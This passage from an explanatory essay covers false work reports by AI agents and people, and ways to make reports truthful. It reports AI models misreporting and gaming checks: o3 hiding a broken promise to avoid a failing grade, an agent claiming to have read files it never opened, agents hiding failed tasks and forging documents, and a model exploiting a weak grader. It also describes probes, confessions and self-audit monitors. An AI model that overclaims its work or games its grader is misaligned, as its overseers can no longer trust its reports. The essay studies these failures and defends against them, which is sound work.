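This is some of the best evidence that a model can have a stable judgement and report something else. If a model gives the same answer to several neutral questions, its view does not depend entirely on the wording. But a neutral question also carries expectations. A model may give one answer as a publicity assistant and another in a quiz because each suits the setting, without holding either view in private. And playing a publicist on request may be closer to acting than to lying.

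The benchmark mostly tests facts that models learned in training, but an agent's report describes what it has just done. Researchers could adapt the method by copying a conversation just before the agent writes its report. They would ask the agent neutrally which files it had opened in one copy, and let it write the report in the other. They can't do this with a human reviewer, who would remember the question when writing the report. A correct answer from the agent would show that it could work out the truth, but it might not have done so until it was asked.

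*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a model's claims depend on its own estimate of the truth at all. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to avoid it, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether a statement is true. The researchers used multiple-choice questions to find the probability that a model gave to each statement. They then recorded whether it asserted the statement in conversation. With r as the correlation between these two things, they defined

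Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

The score measures how little a reporter's claims depend on his beliefs. Someone who asserts only what he believes scores 0, and so does someone who always asserts the opposite, because his claims still depend entirely on his beliefs. Someone who tosses a coin to decide what to say scores about 1. In tests where models acted as shopping assistants, reinforcement learning from human feedback raised the average score from about 0.38 to 0.67. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training made the models less committed to reporting the truth without confusing them about what it was.

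However, a reporter can get a high score without being indifferent to the truth. Suppose an agent does ten jobs and is equally confident that it has finished five of them and that it has not finished the other five. It reports the first five as done, along with four of the unfinished ones. The correlation is then

r = (5 × 1 − 0 × 4) / √(5 × 5 × 9 × 1) = 5/15 ≈ 0.33

so the index is 0.67. This agent may know exactly which jobs are unfinished and lie about nearly all of them. Another agent might say "done" nine times out of ten by habit and get the same score. The index measures how loosely claims are tied to beliefs, but it cannot distinguish habit from lies that all lean in one direction.

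The agent's other behaviour might help to show whether it is withholding an assessment or saying "done" out of habit. If it keeps steering the user away from the three unread files, it must have some way of telling them apart from the other seven. An agent acting out of habit would mention the unread files as readily as the others.

### Self-deception in people

People can also make false reports without consciously hiding anything. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in the 1970s that people deceive themselves so that they can deceive others more effectively. A liar has to remember two versions of events and may look nervous, while someone who believes the flattering version avoids both problems. In a 2011 paper with the psychologist William von Hippel, Trivers argued that people often deceive themselves by controlling what they learn, for example by ending their search for evidence once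 they like what they have found.

Schwardmann and van der Weele tested the theory in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), using two experiments with 688 participants in total. After the participants completed a difficult mental task, the researchers told half of them that they could earn money by convincing other people, face to face, that they had done well. Before these conversations, all participants privately estimated their own performance and were paid more for accurate estimates. Those who expected to persuade somebody were more overconfident than the others. The researchers also raised some participants' confidence with imperfect feedback, which made them more persuasive.

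A project manager who has to defend a schedule may therefore come to sincerely believe it before he presents it. He might then give his boss too hopeful an answer even in private, with a reward for accuracy. So when a reporter's private and public answers match, both may still be too hopeful, because he may have shaded the truth when he formed his belief.

In the logic puzzles, rewarding the models for calling conclusions provable moved both their answers and the probe's scores in that direction. This partly parallels what Trivers describes, but his explanation depends on listeners who can spot a liar, and a grader that reads only text has no access to a model's activations. A similar pressure to avoid detection might appear if developers used a probe's score as part of the reward, since a model could then score better by changing the activations the probe reads. Bottman and Oblomkov cite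 an experiment by Fel and colleagues (2026) in which a probe remained largely reliable under such training, as long as the training method could not directly calculate how to change the activations to improve the probe's score.

An older experiment on people resembles the probe studies even more closely. Gur and Sackeim (1979) played participants recorded voices and asked which were their own. People's skin conducts electricity slightly better when they hear themselves, and this sometimes happened even when participants failed to identify their own voice. Gur and Sackeim took this as evidence that the participants both knew and did not know whose voice it was. In 1983 Douglas and Gibbins reported a similar mismatch with the voices of acquaintances, which participants had no obvious motive to deny recognizing. The participants' bodies may have responded to a familiar sound before they had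 decided whose voice it was. A probe that finds the truth in a bluffing model could be detecting a similarly preliminary response.

### What follows from each possibility

If an agent has a concealed belief, its overclaim is close to an ordinary lie. The best candidate so far for such a case is the transcript in which a late version of OpenAI's o3 reasoned that an honest admission would get a failing grade, broke its promise and said nothing about it. A principal has reason to doubt such an agent's reassuring answers to direct questions, because whatever led it to leave the truth out of its report may also affect its answers. Candid answers to low-stakes questions would not show that it could be trusted when an admission would count against it.

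An agent may have the information it needs for an accurate report but have nothing that makes it check that information while writing. This would explain why Greenblatt's agents admitted so readily to unfinished work. Calling such a report a lie would be misleading, and a specific question could help a lot. "Which of the ten files did you not open?" makes the agent compare the list with what it did, while "Are you happy with your review?" may not. A probe might also warn the principal that something was wrong, though she would need to test it on that kind of work first.

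Questions and probes will produce answers even if the agent has no stable judgement. It might say that its review was thorough when the user sounds pleased and superficial when the user sounds worried. Asking the same question in several ways would expose this, because the answers would contradict one another. The principal could not then treat the most candid-sounding answer as the agent's real opinion, and to assess the review she would have to check which files the agent opened.

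Which description fits a model may depend on the task. If an agent logs that it found no drug dose and then gives the user one, its report contradicts a judgement it had already written down. An agent asked whether a research plan is good may never have formed a judgement. For most false work reports, unused information or an unstable judgement explains the evidence at least as well as a concealed belief does.

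## What makes reports more truthful?

A principal who wants more truthful reports can change what the reporter gains from them, who hears bad news, who checks it and who is free to contradict it. She can also tell the reporter to be honest. Organisations have tried all of these on people, and researchers are now trying close equivalents on AI systems.

### Paying for accuracy

In Prendergast's model of yes men, the worker's pay depends on his manager's opinion because nobody learns the truth in time. When the truth does come out, the manager can instead use a scoring rule, a formula that compares the probability the worker stated with what happened. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. For an event with stated probability q, the penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't.

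Suppose a project manager privately thinks his team has a 60 per cent chance of finishing by June, but reports 90 per cent. He will lose 0.01 if the team finishes and 0.81 if it doesn't, so he expects to lose

0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33

If he reports 60 per cent, he expects to lose

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24

If a forecaster's penalty is the squared error of the probability he reports, he minimizes his expected penalty by reporting what he believes. When his real estimate is p and he reports q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². His report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p.

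Exaggerating from 60 to 90 therefore worsens the manager's expected score by 0.3², or 0.09. If his boss likes confidence enough that saying 90 earns him goodwill worth more than 0.09 on the same scale, he will say 90. Saying 65 worsens his expected score by only 0.0025. If every extra percentage point earned him a bonus of 0.002, he would do best to report 70. So a scoring rule may reduce exaggeration without ending it if the manager's career still depends on looking confident.

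The rule also needs an outcome that everyone can see. Everyone can see whether the team finishes by June, but there may never be a clear test of whether the design is sound. Managers also have some control over whether they meet their own deadlines, so one who reports a zero per cent chance of finishing by June can get a perfect score by letting the deadline pass.

### Company prediction markets

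In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 for an on-time launch trades at 60 cents, the traders as a group put the chance at about 60 per cent. An engineer who knows the launch will be late can profit by betting against an on-time launch, without having to tell her boss.

In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. Google let all its employees trade, and its markets covered more than 60 per cent of the company's quarterly goals. The prizes were small, roughly $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter.

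The prediction markets at Ford, Google and Koch all made better forecasts than the companies' experts. The fairest comparison is at Ford, where specialists forecast weekly car sales. The market's average squared error was 25 per cent lower than theirs, although a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. At Google and Koch, the experts had only helped to set up the bets, and they may have put less effort into their estimates.

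Traders at Google and Ford were still too optimistic. Ford's employees bet on which proposed car features would appeal to focus groups, and they overrated features with mixed support among the traders. At Google, people who worked on a project, or who had friends working on it, tended to bet on its success, but they made only about 10 per cent of the trades. Longer-serving engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money, and the optimism among Google's traders faded over time.

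Managers at Google acted on bad news from one of the company's prediction markets. The company had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive, and traders expected it to fail again. Another executive told a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Managers changed the plan and filled the post that quarter. Cowgill was not a neutral observer, because he had helped create Google's prediction markets, but the trading data don't depend on his impressions.

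A more accurate forecast is of little use if managers don't want it. Google's first prediction market closed in 2011, after its creators had failed to turn it into a public product. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Schwarz describes trying to interest managers in a second one, which he built. Most of the managers who forecast the company's need for computers accepted that the market would make their forecasts more accurate, but had little to gain from greater accuracy. A vice-president at Waymo, a self-driving car company, told Schwarz that the market's forecasts would help spread information between divisions, which went against his own division's goal of restricting it.

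### Rewarding evidence in AI training

The simplest way to reward accuracy when training an AI model is to reward only claims backed by evidence. Bottman and Oblomkov did this with their logic puzzles, where a model can support either answer with evidence that the grader can check. When only answers with valid evidence earned a reward, the models stayed at least 90 per cent honest throughout. This would not work for their programming task, where a grader that rewarded only proven claims would never reward the right answer about a sound program.

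When a grader has to reward some unproved claims, one proposed schedule is "generous, then cut". The developer starts with a high reward for valid evidence, so that the model keeps looking for evidence and gets better at finding it. Once attempts succeed often enough, the developer can lower the reward, and honest attempts will still earn more on average than bluffs.

They tested this on harder puzzles, with a target reward for evidence of 1.39 times the reward for a bluff. The model's attempts succeeded 66 per cent of the time at first, so an attempt earned on average 0.66 × 1.39 ≈ 0.92 times as much as a bluff. In three runs that used the target reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4 and 15 per cent and recovered to only 20 to 47 per cent by the end. After a first phase that rewarded only valid evidence, attempts succeeded 77 per cent of the time, which raised their average reward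 under the target to 0.77 × 1.39 ≈ 1.07 times that of a bluff. In three runs that then switched to the target reward, honesty never fell below 67 per cent and ended at 78 to 82 per cent.

The grader has to check the evidence during the generous phase. In one run on easier puzzles, the grader instead rewarded honest answers at random. The model did not get better at finding evidence, and after the cut its honesty fell to 29 per cent before recovering to 83 per cent. In the matching run with real checks, honesty stayed between 89 and 99 per cent.

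A developer can't simply keep the rewards for finding faults high, because very high rewards led the programming models to report faults in sound programs. The schedule has also been tested only on puzzles. It offers little help with a claim such as "this research plan is promising", because no grader can check the evidence for it.

### Protecting people who admit mistakes

People also hide mistakes because the person they would tell can punish them. American aviation deals with this by having an organisation other than the regulator collect the reports. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates and can penalise pilots, opened a programme for reporting safety problems. After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union said the FAA could not be the one to receive the reports and proposed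 NASA, the space agency, which does not police pilots.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can now report problems in confidence to NASA, through a system the FAA pays for. A federal regulation quoted by NASA (2016) forbids the FAA to use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it will waive the penalty for someone who reported the incident to NASA, provided that they did so within 10 days and had no violation in the previous five years, and that the incident does not reveal a lack of competence (NASA, 2021).

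NASA (2017) counted more than 1,485,000 reports in 41 years, up from none in six months. But the number of reports is a poor guide to how often mistakes happen. A pilot who strays from his assigned altitude while a controller is watching has a strong reason to report it within 10 days. If he is sure that nobody noticed, he has less to gain.

The exceptions stop reckless pilots from escaping punishment by filing a report, but they also give people less reason to report the most serious cases. Small companies would find the system hard to copy. NASA can conceal the identity of one pilot among many thousands, but if someone reports that a four-person project is failing, the boss can probably guess who reported it.

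### Confessions from AI models

AI developers can separate an admission from its consequences more completely, because they decide what each training score affects. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the model should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the score for the main answer. A model that cheated on a task can therefore raise its confession score by admitting it, without lowering its task score.

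In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model decided to approximate the lengths, but it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had counted. The first sentence it marked as 12 words had 11. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. This seems to be a share of all answers, including those with nothing to confess. If the model broke its instructions in 20 out of 100 answers, for example, it would have failed to confess to more than a fifth of its violations.

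OpenAI also trained a model with a grader that was easy to fool. The model's main answers got worse while appearing to improve, because it learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. The same grader scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI suggests that an honest account is usually easier to produce than a false one consistent enough to convince a grader. That advantage could shrink as models get better at inventing consistent stories.

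OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. Most of the violations that confessions missed came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not detected, and rewarding honesty can't make a model report a mistake it hasn't detected. A user who sees only the main answer will still be misled, unless somebody asks for the confession and passes it on.

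The method also depends on what the developer does with the confessions. If a developer released whichever model confessed least, it would favour models that hide their mistakes. It would have the same problem as the FAA in 1975, which collected admissions and could also punish people for them.

### Checking the record

Audits can deter false reports as well as catch them. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. Some villages learned that government auditors would examine their project, while the others faced about a 4 per cent chance of an audit. Engineers then took samples from the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. The gap between reported spending and the engineers' estimates was 8 percentage points smaller in villages that expected an audit. However, officials in those villages gave more jobs to their relatives, perhaps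 because auditors were less likely to object to that.

Auditors have incentives of their own. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just under the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested assigning auditors to factories at random, paying them from a central fund and having other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the factories reduced their pollution. Several things changed at once, so the experiment can't show how much independence from the factory contributed by itself.

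An AI agent's transcript can make its claims easy to check. Claude Opus 5 claimed to have read 221 files when it had opened 175. A user who picked ten of the file names at random and searched for them in the transcript would have had about a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one unopened file. A simple program could check all 221. Neither check would show whether the agent had read the files carefully.

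Asking another AI to compare the report with the transcript is less reliable. When Xu and colleagues gave AI judges the full transcript as well as the task, its files and the final report, DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked false reports as riskier than truthful ones about 83 per cent of the time, up from about 78 per cent without the transcript. GPT-4o-mini got slightly worse, falling from about 79 to 77 per cent. The researchers suspect that tool errors and abandoned drafts in long transcripts distract the judge.

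A system called MCAIR makes an AI agent check its own work. A probe reads the model's internal activity at each step and estimates the risk of a false report. If the risk exceeds 50 per cent, the system interrupts the agent and asks whether it has evidence for its progress, whether any tool failed and whether it needs to disclose a substitute source. The system repeats the check before the agent delivers its report, and tells it to replace unsupported claims with an admission. The table shows the percentage of reports that falsely implied success in tests on two small open models.

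| Model and instructions | Without self-audit | With self-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, told not to give up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, told to report failures | 37.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, told not to give up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, told to report failures | 33.1% | 9.8% |

The rate fell by an average of 40.6 percentage points, from about 57 to 16 per cent. Both kinds of check contributed. Gemma's average rate was 17.2 per cent with all the checks, 35.7 per cent without the final one and 30.7 per cent without the earlier ones.

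These comparisons don't include an agent that audits itself on every task, so they can't show how much the probe adds beyond the questions alone. Xu and colleagues didn't study the opposite error, in which an agent finishes a task but doesn't say so, so an audit that made agents doubt real successes could look better in these results than it would to a user. The system also needs access to a model's internal activity, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

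### Inviting dissent

When no record can settle a dispute over the facts, a principal can ask other people to argue for a different conclusion. In 1976, CIA director George H. W. Bush let panels of outside experts compete with the agency's analysts in assessing the Soviet military. Critics had complained that the agency's estimates played down the danger.

The best-known panel, usually called Team B and chaired by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined the Soviet Union's strategic aims. It had access to secret intelligence and concluded that the CIA had seriously underestimated Soviet ambitions. But according to the panel's report, the organisers had deliberately chosen members who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The panel's conclusion was therefore weak evidence that the agencies were wrong.

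Anne Hessing Cahn described some of the panel's errors in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1993. The panel predicted that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the number it actually had. The panel also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way to detect submarines without using sound, and suggested that the lack of evidence might mean the navy had already deployed one. The analysts who later took Iraq's denials as proof of hidden weapons reasoned similarly.

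Team B made one fair criticism, that the CIA's analysts tended to assume Soviet leaders thought like American ones. An outside panel can expose such a shared assumption. Bush could have learned more by choosing a panel whose members disagreed with one another, or by having both sides make forecasts that someone could score later.

A principal can also appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's view whatever he really thinks. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that groups produced more and better solutions when one member sincerely disagreed than when someone only pretended to. Protecting an engineer who already has doubts is therefore probably better than appointing a colleague to argue against the group.

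With AI systems, researchers can assign the opposing sides and measure whether their arguments help a judge find the right answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they saw no arguments. AI judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent. The models could quote the story, and the software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some protection against invented evidence.

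Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) later tested debate on a wider range of questions and got more mixed results when the judge was not missing any information. Debate also needs a model that will make the best case against a claim. Otherwise, a second AI may accept the first one's excuses, as some AI reviewers do.

### Asking for honesty

The simplest remedy is to tell reporters to be honest, but one of the best-known pieces of evidence that this works on people has been discredited. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) found that people reported information such as their car's mileage more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form instead of the bottom. In 2020 the researchers reported that they could not reproduce the effect. The journal retracted the original study the next year, after other researchers found evidence that somebody had fabricated the mileage data.

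Instructions have a clearer effect on AI agents. Guo and colleagues told three models not to guess or simulate results and to report any problems promptly. The share of tasks in which the models hid a failure fell from 63.8 to 25 per cent for a DeepSeek model, from 83.3 to 50 per cent for Kimi K2 and from 77.5 to 30 per cent for GLM-4.5. In tests by Xu and colleagues, telling models to report failures also helped, but removing an instruction not to give up made no difference to Gemma and only a modest difference to Qwen.

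Asking for less at once can also help. Guo and colleagues asked agents to download a document and then use it for a second task. When they removed the second task, the DeepSeek model hid 70 per cent of failed downloads instead of 90, and Kimi K2 hid 76 per cent instead of 90. GLM-4.5 barely changed. But the models did not forge fewer documents, and two forged slightly more.

A developer can also write the norm into the principles it uses to train a model, so that users don't have to repeat it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists standards that a conscientious professional would follow. One is being honest about "what you did and didn't do", about mistakes, and about how confident the model is in its conclusions.

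Claude Opus 5 came out six months later. It still made false claims in most of the file reviews it left incomplete, although it misled less often than the other models Smyth and colleagues tested. The constitution may have contributed to this better result, but outsiders can't separate its effect from that of the rest of Anthropic's training.
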